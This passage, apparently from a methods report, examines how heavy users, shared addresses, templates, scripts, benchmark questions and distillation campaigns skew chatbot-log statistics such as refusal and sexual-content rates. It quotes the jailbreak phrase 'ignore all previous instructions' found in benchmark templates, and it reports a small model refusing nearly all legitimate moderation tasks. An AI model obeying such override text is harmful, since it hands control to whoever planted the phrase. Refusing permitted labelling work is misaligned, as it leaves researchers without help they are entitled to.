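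Gupta and colleagues think that many of these people enjoyed reading endless variations, but acknowledge that they can't know this without asking them. They also saw signs of what gamers call re-rolling, or restarting until the result is satisfactory. The most prolific user would open conversation after conversation with the same prompt and eventually add part of one of the model's replies to it. This may have been one long effort to write a story, but each restart appears in the log as a separate conversation.

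### Copilot's most active users

WildChat is an unusual service, so this degree of concentration may not be typical. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Bing Copilot, a mainstream product that identifies users by account logins and cookies instead of network addresses.

The Copilot study drew two samples of conversations from April to September 2024, after removing content that probably came from bots. To follow people from their first use, it excluded everyone who had already appeared between January and March. The first sample describes the traffic and contains about 1,000 conversations from each day, or 175,061 in all. The second contains about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and about 250 more with 50 days or more. It includes all 812,650 conversations that these 11,905 people had with Copilot in the period. The average of 68 conversations per person results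 from this design, which deliberately includes about as many people with 49 active days as with one.

Hicke and Tomlinson divided users into groups with low activity (1 to 10 days), middle activity (11 to 25) and high activity (26 or more), and did the same for WildChat. A language model assigned each conversation to one of thirty topics. The groups differed in the share of their conversations that fell under some of these topics.

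| Topic | Copilot, low activity | Copilot, high activity | WildChat, low activity | WildChat, high activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 14.9% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Small talk | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Adult | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Copilot's most active users used it more for programming and writing, and less for travel questions, than its least active users did. In WildChat, even people who appeared on only a few days did a lot of programming and creative writing.

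Hicke and Tomlinson compared whole distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages two lists of percentages category by category and measures how far each list is from that average. It is 0 when the lists are identical and rises as they differ. For topics, the divergence from WildChat was 0.28 for Copilot's low-activity users and 0.19 for its high-activity users. For the type of task, such as looking up a fact or generating text, the values were 0.34 and 0.26. WildChat as a whole is closer to Copilot's most active users than to its least active ones, although it differs from both. Hicke and Tomlinson think the likely reason is Hugging Face's audience. Gupta and colleagues add that the WildChat service lacked the usual limits on use, which may have attracted people who wanted to test what the model would produce.

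Learning through practice seems to explain little of the difference among Copilot users. Hicke and Tomlinson followed individuals over time and found little change, and people who later became heavy users behaved differently from others from the beginning. Differences between activity groups were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals, and changes in the whole population about three times as large. Text generation, for example, rose from 6.1% to 11.6% of tasks, mainly because newcomers used Copilot differently from earlier users.

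Stable habits make a user's conversations resemble one another, which makes a per-conversation rate less precise. The rate can also drift over several months simply because new users with different habits have arrived.

### Sensitive topics among heavy users

The Copilot data point the opposite way from the fiction study, where heavy users were more interested in sexual or emotional content. Adult topics made up 0.6% of Copilot conversations in the low-activity group and 0.2% in the high-activity group, so a per-conversation rate would understate how common these topics are for the average user.

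In WildChat, Hicke and Tomlinson found a higher share of adult conversations in the high-activity group, but the share was below 1% in both groups. Gupta and colleagues labelled 10% of English WildChat conversations as sexually explicit. Much of the difference probably comes from the labelling, because Hicke and Tomlinson allowed only one topic per conversation and a model could reasonably label an erotic story as creative writing.

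*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, found a different pattern among people who talked to ChatGPT aloud through Advanced Voice Mode. Anyone who was among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages on any day of the study counted as a power user from then on. The study compared this group with a random sample of Advanced Voice Mode users.

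Automatic classifiers then checked the transcripts for emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness, expressions of affection or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. Power users triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group did, and some, including the one for pet names, more than twice as often. Some of this difference could come from conversation length, because longer conversations contain more text that could trigger a classifier.

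Even power users differed greatly from each other, as a closer look at about 6,000 who spoke mostly English showed. For most classifiers, the majority of these users rarely triggered the classifier, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. So even in a log with many heavy users, the examples of a particular feature can come largely from a few people.

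The Copilot and ChatGPT results don't contradict each other. Emotional conversation is different from pornography, people may talk differently from how they type, and a person can be active on many days without sending unusually many messages on any of them. Researchers therefore have to measure the sign of the covariance separately for each feature and service.

The size of the service also limits the share of conversations a small group can supply. More than 400 million people used ChatGPT each week when Phang and colleagues wrote. If each held at least one conversation a week, 1,000 users holding 1,000 conversations each would supply no more than 0.25% of the total. In WildChat, by contrast, about 200 people could supply a quarter of the English conversations.

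### When an address is not a person

All the WildChat figures depend on counting each hashed IP address as one person. This makes use look more concentrated than it is when several people share an address, and less concentrated when a heavy user's address changes and they are counted as several lighter users.

A shared identifier can make many people look like one user, as an older example from telephone records shows. In one day's records of 51 million AT&T customers, a single number received 375,746 calls, or about 260 a minute. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* observes that many people must have been answering that number.

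Gupta and colleagues tried to correct for people being counted as several users because they had used several addresses. They treated two addresses in the same state as one person if both had sent very similar prompts of more than 30 characters. This reduced the count by 22%, from 12,947 addresses to 10,082 estimated users. The method works well for someone who repeats a distinctive story at home and in a café. It misses people who change both address and subject, and it can't separate people who share an address. As the researchers acknowledge, it can also merge strangers who have copied the same widely used prompt. Because it links addresses in chains, one popular prompt could cause many people in a large state to be counted as a single user.

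Hicke and Tomlinson were more concerned about shared addresses. In the later edition, WildChat-4.8M, they removed every address linked to more than three countries, states or languages, and every address with more than 161 conversations. They chose 161 because it was the highest conversation count that at least ten addresses had. The filter removed 3,099 addresses (fewer than 0.2% of those in their copy of the data) and 677,000 conversations (about 21%).

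A limit of 161 can exclude one very active person as well as an office network. It would exclude the user with more than 900 conversations and the one who restarted a story thousands of times, unless their conversations were spread over several addresses. This may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. In Gupta and colleagues' analysis, the heaviest users asked mostly for fiction, whereas Hicke and Tomlinson found that creative writing was less common among high-activity WildChat users than among low-activity ones. The studies also differ in languages, dates and definitions, but the filter alone could reverse the relationship by removing the most prolific writers.

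Imprecise identification may also be one reason activity groups differed less in WildChat than in Copilot, a possibility Hicke and Tomlinson raise. If a heavy user is recorded as ten light ones, that user's conversations are counted in the light group, which makes the groups look more alike. Their comparison of WildChat as a whole with Copilot is less affected, because it doesn't depend on matching conversations to people.

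A program that sends its requests from many addresses causes a similar problem on a larger scale. In the first full edition of WildChat, each address had about five conversations on average. In Hicke and Tomlinson's copy of the later edition, the average was about 1.7 before filtering and 1.4 afterwards. They found that the numbers of conversations and addresses both jumped suddenly late in the period, which they trace to prompts built from identical templates. Such prompts make up 39% of the dataset. To avoid most of them, they based their main analysis on conversations from before September 2024. Taking one conversation per address would not have removed this traffic, because a script that uses a new address for each request is recorded as many users with one conversation each.

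## Templates, scripts and benchmark questions

When a script uses a new address for each request, researchers can't detect it by counting addresses, so they look for repeated text. But repeated text doesn't always come from a program. A log may hold a thousand copies of a prompt because one person keeps returning to it, a thousand strangers copied it from the same website, a program sends it, or it is a popular way to test a new model. Researchers can't tell from the text alone how many people sent it, which could be anywhere from one to a thousand.

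### Four causes of repeated text

The writer who restarted one fan story thousands of times was a person repeating a request. A template is a long piece of prompt text that many conversations reuse word for word, changing only the input. Scripted traffic consists of conversations that a program sends. A test prompt is a question someone asks to see how the model performs, not because they need the answer.

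| Cause | People behind 1,000 conversations | Traces one might expect in a log |
|---|---|---|
| One person repeating a request | One | One address or a few, small changes of wording, pauses for sleep |
| Many people pasting one template | Up to 1,000 | Many addresses, the same opening with varied inputs |
| A program sending requests | One operator, who may serve any number of customers | Sudden bursts or a constant rate day and night, from one address or thousands |
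| Someone testing the model | One or many | Well-known questions, often just after a new model comes out |

The testing row describes a purpose, while the other rows describe who sends the text and how. A researcher who runs a benchmark through a script therefore fits two rows. Some real cases are harder to classify.

Hicke and Tomlinson found that 145,547 conversations in WildChat-4.8M begin with a template that tells the chatbot to write descriptions for Midjourney, a program that makes images from text. The user then supplies a concept. The template looks like a text that many people pasted. Its timing is consistent with that, since it is the only one of the ten most common templates in the log that did not arrive in intense bursts after September 2024. However, a program that sent it at a low rate for months would produce a similar pattern, and Hicke and Tomlinson don't report how many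 addresses sent each template. If people did paste it, each conversation is a genuine request and belongs in a description of what people ask for, although a few people may have made thousands of these requests.

A single template can also dominate a category. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on the earlier WildChat data, requests for Midjourney prompts made up most of a category Clio named "Generate diverse digital content and marketing materials". Someone who saw only the category's name and size would conclude that marketing was a leading use of the chatbot.

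The most common template gives the model the role of Zexy, an AI in a group chat for the online game Blockman Go, with instructions to be conversational and add emoji. A program almost certainly inserts these instructions before each group member's message, since nobody would type them every time. The conversations are therefore scripted traffic by the definition above, but the messages may come from hundreds of players, and a player who asks Zexy for something forbidden has made a real request that the model may refuse. Discarding these conversations would remove real people's messages, while keeping them would attribute the requests to whichever addresses the program used.

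In the third case, one person repeatedly submits a long story opening, editing it by hand between attempts. Whether a search for templates detects this depends on where the edits fall. If the writer changes a character's name in the first line each time, no two conversations begin with the same text. If the edits come near the end, hundreds of conversations begin with the same long passage, and a program that looks only at how conversations begin will treat the writer as it treats Zexy.

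### The template count in WildChat-4.8M

Hicke and Tomlinson counted a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations in the dataset began with exactly the same 500 characters. They found 774 such openings, which together cover 39% of the data. The percentages refer to their copy of the dataset, with about 3.2 million conversations, so templates account for roughly 1.25 million of them. The ten most common are these:

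| What the template asks for | Conversations | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from "Zexy" in a Blockman Go group | 200,698 | 6.27% |
| Image descriptions for Midjourney | 145,547 | 4.55% |
| Synthetic data showing two styles of thinking | 44,020 | 1.38% |
| Russian articles about a named film or series | 33,691 | 1.05% |
| A decision on whether a text is a job description | 24,949 | 0.78% |
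| Vietnamese question-and-answer pairs about a passage | 21,045 | 0.66% |
| Labels for names and concepts in financial text | 18,348 | 0.57% |
| Recipe ingredients in a standard format | 17,099 | 0.53% |
| French translations of recipe data | 15,589 | 0.49% |
| Short summaries of job advertisements | 14,185 | 0.44% |

The top ten together account for 535,171 conversations, or 16.7% of the data, while the other 764 average about 930 each. Apart from Zexy and Midjourney, the top ten are mostly tasks that a business or developer would give a model in bulk, such as sorting job advertisements or translating recipes. Several openings begin with "System", the usual label for instructions that a developer gives a model separately from the user's message. This suggests someone wrote them for a program and then sent the instructions and the user's message together through WildChat's chat box.

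Three of the ten templates contain the phrase "ignore all previous instructions", which is familiar from jailbreak prompts, but here it introduces film articles and job advertisements. Searching the log for that phrase to count jailbreak attempts would pick up at least 72,825 harmless conversations from these three templates alone.

There may be fewer than 774 operators, because that figure counts openings, and a developer who revises a prompt four times creates up to five templates. The two job-advertisement templates, for example, probably come from the same project, since both start with the same warning and give the model the role of a recruiter.

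The share of scripted traffic could be lower or higher than 39%. Some of the templated conversations may come from people, as the Midjourney ones probably do, and the fan-story writer could have produced a template alone. But the rule also misses scripts with short prompts and scripts that put the changing text first. Hicke and Tomlinson say their definition is restrictive and probably misses other traffic of this kind. When they removed every templated conversation, the bursts late in the dataset shrank by more than half, but the numbers of conversations and users remained abnormally high.

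### Bursts from new addresses

Hicke and Tomlinson plotted the daily numbers of conversations and addresses, along with the share of each day's conversations that came from returning users, meaning addresses that had been active before. This share fell sharply when the templated traffic rose.

Suppose the chatbot normally has 2,000 conversations a day, and 800 of them, or 40%, come from addresses it has seen on earlier days. A program then adds 8,000 conversations a day. If the program uses one address, that address counts as a returning user from the second day on, and the returning share rises to 8,800 in 10,000, or 88%. If it uses a new address for every request, the share falls to 800 in 10,000, or 8%. The actual share fell, so most of the added traffic must have come from addresses that had not appeared before.

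The identical 500-character openings point to a program rather than a sudden crowd of new visitors, which would otherwise have the same effect. A program could produce the pattern in at least two ways. It could send its requests through a service that keeps changing its network address. Or a developer could build WildChat's free chatbot into an app that contacts it from each customer's own device, so that many of the addresses would belong to real people who had never heard of WildChat. Nothing in the log shows which of these happened, so the number of people involved is unclear.

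In either case, the traffic gets past Hicke and Tomlinson's limit of 161 conversations per address. Their cutoff date removes most of it but keeps the earlier templated conversations, including the Midjourney ones. They report that removing these as well made no significant difference to the trends they studied.

### How researchers detect repeated prompts

Exact matching is the simplest method. The analyst removes trivial differences, such as capital letters and extra spaces, and counts how often each remaining text occurs. The result is easy to check because every group contains a single text. But prompts that differ by even one word go into separate groups. Midjourney conversations that end with different concepts count as different prompts, so exact matching misses almost all of the second-largest template in WildChat-4.8M. It also groups together unrelated people who type "hello".

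Matching openings can find templates even when the input inserted into them changes. The analyst cuts each user's first message after a fixed number of characters, groups identical openings and keeps the groups above a minimum size. Both numbers involve a compromise. A cut at 500 characters misses a template whose fixed part is 300 characters, because the input that follows differs between conversations. A cut at 50 would catch it, but would also group unrelated requests that start with the same stock phrase. A minimum of 100 conversations excludes a script that ran 99 times. The method also ignores everything after the cut. If many people paste the same long role-play instructions and then ask for different things, their conversations form one group, even if the model refuses some of the requests and answers the rest.

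A third method compares meaning. A model converts each prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding, as Clio does with its summaries. The analyst then calculates how similar each pair of lists is. The usual measure for two lists a and b is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts have little in common. Pairs of texts that score above a chosen threshold count as duplicates.

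The similarity threshold is a matter of judgement. *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, a study by the team behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, used 0.7. The researchers chose that value by reading pairs of prompts and deciding when both meant the same thing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of that leaderboard, required more than 0.95. The two studies also used different embedding models, which can give the same pair of prompts different similarity scores, so nobody can convert one threshold into the other.

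Embeddings find rewordings that the other methods miss, but they can also group together requests that differ in ways that affect refusals. If two prompts share two pages of instructions and differ only in the final question, they may be scored as similar largely because of the shared pages, even when the model would answer one question and refuse the other.

The groups also depend on which text is embedded. For their map of WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, Deng and colleagues embedded only the user's first message, because embedding whole conversations gave less intuitive groups. Two conversations that open with a greeting therefore appear close together on the map, even if one turns to homework and the other to an explicit story. When Deng and colleagues put all languages on one map, some groups reflected the language more than the subject, so they made a separate map for each language. As a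 result, a template and its translation may end up in different groups.

Duplicate rates also rise with the size of the log, even when the users are the same. When Arena compared each prompt with those from earlier days, the share with no close match fell as earlier prompts accumulated, then settled between 70% and 80%.

None of the three methods identifies the sender. Researchers have to combine the text with addresses and times to do that. Two thousand copies of a prompt sent from one address at even intervals, day and night, probably came from a program. If a thousand addresses each sent two copies over a year, the senders were probably people pasting a template, though a program could produce the same pattern by changing its address and working slowly. Researchers can make this check in WildChat but not in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which includes neither addresses nor times.

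### Riddles and greetings in the Chatbot Arena

Visitors to the Chatbot Arena enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Each comparison is called a battle. Because the site exists for testing models, the purpose of a prompt is harder to tell than usual. Someone who asks about a spreadsheet may need the help and also want to see which model does better, but stock questions are easier to recognise as tests.

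Arena examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. About 75% of each day's prompts had no close match on any earlier day. The main sources of repeats included greetings such as "hi" in various languages, which made up 2.1% of the data, and riddles that many models get wrong, such as how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry" or whether 9.11 is larger than 9.8. People asked these riddles especially when a new model appeared. The share of new prompts dropped sharply in the week of 8 August, when many people tried the strawberry question and OpenAI updated GPT-4o.

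The third source was people who asked the same thing several times in a row. They would enter a prompt, vote, start a new battle with two different models and enter the prompt again. When Arena compared each prompt with everything before it, including prompts from the same day, 65% were unique. Removing repeats by the same user on the same day raised this to 80%. (One sentence in the study describes the 65% as prompts already seen, but the other figures fit only if they were unique. If 35 of every 100 prompts are repeats and the same user sent 60% of those, removing these 21 leaves 65 unique prompts out of 79, or 82%.)

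Arena welcomes this habit because the same person judges several pairs of models on the same question. For the same reason, the habit would help someone compare how often models refuse.

Stock tests can raise or lower a refusal rate. A model has no reason to refuse the strawberry riddle, so the rate falls in a week when many people send it. Other tests check what a model will refuse, and these can raise the rate. Tamkin and colleagues found more prompts testing models' abilities and limits in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which draws partly on the early Arena, than on Claude.ai. One large cluster in LMSYS-Chat-1M was titled "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content".

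The Arena team reduces the influence of very common prompts on its rankings by limiting how many times each one counts (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024, *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*). The team cut each of the most common 0.1% of prompts, about 1,000 texts and mostly greetings, to 25 occurrences, the count for a prompt at the 99.9th percentile. This removed about 8.6% of the votes.

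A prompt entered 10,000 times therefore keeps 25 votes, while one entered 20 times keeps all 20. The rule limits votes per prompt, so it does little about a heavy user who asks thousands of different questions. Li and colleagues found that first-time users often start with the same greetings, so the rule mainly reduces the weight of beginners. That is sensible for a leaderboard, because a reply to "hello" reveals little about a model's ability. In a study of refusals, the same rule would remove many conversations in which the model had no reason to refuse, and so raise the measured refusal rate.

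Published Arena data can't be used to measure how common repetition was, because the team removes duplicates before release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* instead uses requests that the Arena sent to models from the company Cohere. Between November 2024 and April 2025, these included 197,217 conversations with a single user message. Removing duplicates eliminated 20.14% of the prompts on average and 26.5% in March 2025, the highest month. Some of these duplicates may be the result of double counting, because each battle sends one prompt to two models, and Cohere would receive it twice if both models were its own.

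The paper also found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Including close matches, identified by embedding, raised this only to 9%, so exact matching found most of these repeats. Exact matching would miss far more in WildChat, where long templates with changing inputs are common.

### Benchmark questions and researchers' own tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to score models. Fewer than 1% of the Arena prompts from 2024 closely matched an item in the widely used benchmarks that Arena checked. People on the site mostly tested models with their own questions or popular riddles.

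Zheng and colleagues warned that LMSYS-Chat-1M may contain questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing conversation. They also sorted the prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 groups by embedding and looked at the prompts nearest the middle of each. Two groups contained many similar prompts with the same template, which they thought scripts might have submitted in batches. They cautioned that the mix of topics might therefore not reflect real use, and left removing duplicates to later work. Deng and colleagues later found an unusual concentration of chemistry questions in the same log. A benchmark run or a class assignment could have produced it.

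Zheng and colleagues left out prompts shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536 before grouping the rest by topic. Their list of topics therefore excludes most greetings and the longest templates. Both are still in the released data, so anyone who calculates a refusal rate from the full million conversations includes them.

Researchers also add scripted traffic to the logs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* used a program that operated a web browser to find out which models companies were testing anonymously on the Arena. The program collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. It first asked "Who are you?" and then an easy question, such as the capital of England, that both models would probably answer equally well, so that it could vote for a tie. The Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its name, so the program should not have affected the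 rankings. But the companies running the models still received its questions among their ordinary requests, so a count of what people ask chatbots would include a few thousand questions about identity that nobody had typed.

*Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) examined published research for benchmark questions that academics had sent to closed models in the first years of ChatGPT. The models' makers could then use those questions for training. *TRUCE* (2024), a paper on keeping benchmarks private, cites this line of work for a total of about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. Researchers worried that models would learn the test questions, which *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* points out is hard for outsiders to check when a company discloses little about its training data. The total shows that a large volume of questions came from experiments, but it doesn't give their share of traffic, because it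 counts benchmark items across many papers and doesn't count ordinary conversations. Companies have also changed their models, services and data policies since then.

### Automated accounts on commercial services

Companies can see data that isn't in public logs, including account details and payments. Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases of abuse that Anthropic found with Clio, all in traffic from Claude.ai's Free and Pro plans.

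In the first case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules. After investigating, Anthropic's staff concluded that the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation and removed them. In the second, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic removed them because they were coordinated; it does not generally remove an account for one explicit request. In the third, the owners of several accounts were reselling access to Claude, so one account could represent many people, as a shared network address can in WildChat.

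Tamkin and colleagues say that several of these operations varied the format of their prompts enough to evade simple text matching. Clio still grouped them because it compares what conversations are about. For the same reason, it may put a person who wants keywords for a small shop's website in the same cluster as the spammers. In a manual check of 5,904 assignments, about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster did not clearly belong there, but even a correct assignment establishes only a conversation's topic. Anthropic therefore had staff review suspicious clusters instead of banning accounts automatically.

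These cases confirm that samples restricted to consumer plans can include automated traffic. Its effect on refusals depends on what is being automated. Keyword requests would rarely be refused, while explicit role-play, which Anthropic's rules prohibit, might often be. Tamkin and colleagues don't say how many accounts or conversations each case involved, or whether the accounts were active during the October 2024 week used for their general statistics.

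Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes much larger operations. Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. In the statement, dated 23 February, Anthropic says three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are Anthropic's own findings about competitors, and the statement doesn't include the underlying records. Anthropic also uses it to argue for restrictions on chip exports.

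Many of these accounts would be hard to pick out by volume, because sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, which a keen human user could reach in a few months. Anthropic says that one network managed more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed its copying traffic with unrelated requests from paying customers. Even a correctly identified fraudulent account in such a network may contain conversations from real people.

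Anthropic traced the campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and, in DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. The wording of the prompts was evidence only when many were seen together. Anthropic's statement gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which would attract no attention on its own, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A rule that looks for identical openings would miss many of these variations, and one that compares meaning would also flag real analysts.

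Most of the traffic was about programming, using software tools and reasoning, which models seldom refuse, so adding it to a sample would probably lower the refusal rate. DeepSeek's smaller campaign also included politically sensitive questions about dissidents and party leaders, because DeepSeek wanted answers that would pass censorship. Claude may have handled those questions differently.

The traffic could also distort a comparison between models. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The new model's early conversations would include an unusual amount of automated programming work, so its refusal rate could look lower than the old model's even if both responded to every request the same way.

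These campaigns' share of Claude's traffic is unknown, because Anthropic doesn't give Claude's total traffic or the dates of the three campaigns. If the 16 million exchanges took place over 100 days, they would be 1.6% of the traffic on a service with 10 million exchanges a day, or 0.16% on one with 100 million. Their share of a single category, such as programming with software tools, would be higher. An exchange may be one turn of a longer conversation, so the number of conversations could be well below 16 million.

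It is also unclear how much of this traffic could have entered the published statistics. The networks spread their requests over Anthropic's API and outside cloud platforms, and the consumer samples exclude both. Moonshot used several types of account, but the statement doesn't specify whether they included Claude.ai accounts. Hicke and Tomlinson don't say how much probable bot content they removed from the Copilot data. These reports cover only the automation that someone detected. A script that sends varied prompts at a human pace from one paid account would count as an ordinary heavy user.

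## Role-play, fiction and sexual content

Many of WildChat's heaviest users asked for stories, and much of that fiction was sexual. Published figures for sexual content in WildChat range from under 1% of conversations to 10%, in large part because researchers count different things and define sexual content differently.

### What the labels mean

Gupta and colleagues define fiction broadly enough to include what-if questions. The example they gave their classifier was a question about what would have happened if Arya, a character in *Game of Thrones*, had been a lady. Zhao and colleagues used a coarser tool to classify 1,000 English conversations from WildChat, and 61.9% fell under "assisting or creative writing", which presumably includes cover letters as well as stories.

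Role-play usually means that the model speaks as a character while the user replies, often as another character. Gupta and colleagues count it as fiction. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), a study of what people disclose to chatbots, lists role-play and story writing as separate tasks, but one conversation can have both labels. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) separates them further by assigning each message to one of 24 categories, with "Write Fiction" under Writing and "Games and Role Play" under Self-Expression.

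Companionship has no agreed label. The nearest of the 24 categories is "Relationships and Personal Reflection", a name that fits both someone confiding in the chatbot as a friend and someone asking for advice about a husband. None of the 24 is for sexual content. When Zheng and colleagues tested models as moderators, they defined sexual content for them as material meant to arouse sexual excitement or promote sexual services, excluding sex education. Read literally, their definition of violence covers most murder mysteries, because it includes any depiction of death or injury.

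"Toxic" is the most misleading of these words because it can cover a tender love scene. WildChat labels a conversation toxic if either of two automatic tools flags any message in it, from the user or the chatbot. This applies to 17% of the English conversations, and most of the flagged material is sexual.

One request can fall under several labels. A WildChat user asked for a scene from the video game *Persona 4* in which two characters turn out to be evil, sensual and devoted to each other. That is fiction, fan fiction and story writing, and a classifier might also label it sexual. OpenAI's scheme would probably label it only "Write Fiction". Classifiers can also miss sexual requests. Zheng and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation filter missed a plain request for chapter ideas for an erotic story. A study that used the filter for sexual content and OpenAI's 24 categories for everything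 else would count that request only as fiction.

About 90% of the English conversations that Gupta and colleagues labelled sexually explicit were also fiction (52,231 of 57,724). They labelled 67,744 fiction conversations toxic, so at least 15,500 of those were toxic but not labelled explicit. Some were probably violent or abusive, and others may have been sexual stories that the language model did not label as explicit.

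### Moderation rates in the public logs

Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation filter on several collections of conversations. It flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat, 3.08% in a 1,000-example sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that people had chosen to share. Users wrote these turns in 2023 and early 2024, and the filter dates from the same period.

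Sexual content accounted for 88.51% of the flagged user turns in WildChat, or 5.35% of all user turns. A breakdown in the paper's appendix gives 5.93% for sexual content, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The filter flagged far fewer turns for harassment, violence and hate.

The gap between WildChat and the LMSYS sample is probably real. The LMSYS sample of a thousand conversations contains about 2,000 user turns, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.8 percentage points, or somewhat more because turns in the same conversation resemble each other. The ShareGPT figure reflects what people share more than how they use chatbots. People seldom publish their erotic stories under a link they have sent to friends, so the rate would probably be low even if they wrote many.

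Zhao and colleagues also used Detoxify, an open-source classifier that scores text for insults, obscenity, threats and similar qualities. They counted a turn as toxic if its score reached 0.1, a low threshold they chose after initial experiments. The two tools often disagreed.

| Rule for calling a turn toxic | User turns | Chatbot turns |
|---|---|---|
| Both tools flag it | 3.73% | 2.50% |
| OpenAI's filter flags it | 6.05% | 5.18% |
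| Detoxify flags it | 8.12% | 3.91% |
| At least one tool flags it | 10.46% | 6.58% |

The tools flagged the same user turns at different rates, and the highest rate was 2.8 times the lowest. The apparent difference between users and the chatbot also depends on the tool. Detoxify flagged user turns about twice as often as chatbot turns, but the difference was much smaller with OpenAI's filter.

Detoxify and OpenAI's filter give different results partly because their categories are defined differently. Detoxify labelled 2.80% of WildChat turns as insults and 2.95% as obscene. OpenAI's filter labelled 0.70% as harassment and has no category for obscenity. A user who swears at a broken spreadsheet could therefore trigger Detoxify without writing anything OpenAI's filter is meant to catch.

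Zhao and colleagues read turns that only one tool had flagged and judged most of them to be toxic. This suggests that each tool misses many toxic turns, and that the 10.46% flagged by at least one tool is closer to the true rate than the 3.73% flagged by both. Detoxify flagged 62% of the turns that OpenAI's filter flagged (3.73 divided by 6.05). If it also caught 62% of all toxic turns, its 8.12% would imply a true rate of roughly 13%. This estimate assumes that neither tool raises false alarms and that turns missed by one tool are no harder for the other to detect. False alarms would make the true rate lower. Both tools probably detect crude language most easily, which would make the true rate higher.

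Zheng and colleagues tested the filter on 110 hand-labelled messages, mostly toxic ones that an earlier version had missed. The updated version scored 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and GPT-4 scored 0.71. Because the researchers picked hard cases, the filter would do better on ordinary traffic. A small Llama 2 model scored almost zero because it refused nearly all the moderation tasks. A researcher who uses a cautious model to label sexual conversations can get the same refusals.

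A claim such as "10% of messages to chatbots are toxic" needs the tool, the threshold and the unit beside it. Comparisons between logs are safer, provided the same version of the same tool produced both figures. WildChat's 10.46% and LMSYS-Chat-1M's 3.08% are not comparable, because only one of them includes Detoxify's flags.

### Sexual and role-play prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M

In LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAI's filter flagged sexual content in 33,968 conversations, which is 3.4% of the log and 62% of all flagged conversations. It flagged harassment in 21,167. The same conversation can count under both.

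Zheng and colleagues' 20 groups of similar prompts give a higher figure. The researchers describe three of the groups as unsafe. The news site Hi-Network gives the title of one as "Requests for explicit and erotic storytelling" and mentions role-playing characters in conversation as a topic outside the unsafe three. The percentages come second-hand from Sumability's *Study Finds 10% of Real-World Chatbot Conversations Focus on Erotic Topics*, which puts explicit stories at 5.71% of the sample, sexual role-play at 3.91% and toxic behaviour at 2.66%.

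The 10% in that headline is the sum of the story and role-play groups, which are made up of prompts rather than conversations. Zheng and colleagues included follow-up messages, so a role-play with twenty replies could supply twenty prompts while a question about Python supplied one. The method also puts every prompt into one of the 20 groups, even if it fits poorly. The 3.4% and the 10% could therefore both be accurate for the same log.

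Sexual content was also spread very unevenly across the models. The filter flagged at least one user message in 3.2% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model, and in 22.8% of conversations with the larger Vicuna-33B, most of them for sexual content. Vicuna-33B had only 3% of the log's conversations. The same developers made both models, so a group of users, perhaps a small one, probably preferred the larger model for erotic writing. The released data has no user identifiers, so outsiders can't check this.

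### Five rates for sexual content

The public logs alone give very different answers to the question of how much chatbot use is sexual.

| Log | Measured by | What counts as sexual | Share | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Zhao and colleagues | OpenAI's filter flags it as sexual | 5.35% | User turns |
| WildChat, English | Gupta and colleagues | A language model calls the request explicit | 10% | Conversations |
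| WildChat, English | Mireshghallah and colleagues | GPT-4 finds a sexual or erotic topic | 6.3% | Conversations, one per address |
| WildChat-4.8M | Hicke and Tomlinson | "Adult" is the conversation's one topic | 0.4% to 0.7% | Conversations, by activity group |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Zheng and colleagues | OpenAI's filter flags any message as sexual | 3.4% | Conversations |

Gupta and colleagues' estimate that 10% of conversations are explicit is probably too low. In their hand-checked sample of 300 conversations, 84% of those the model labelled explicit were explicit, but the model found only 69% of the explicit ones. Correcting for both errors gives about 12%, though the sample contains too few explicit conversations for a precise correction.

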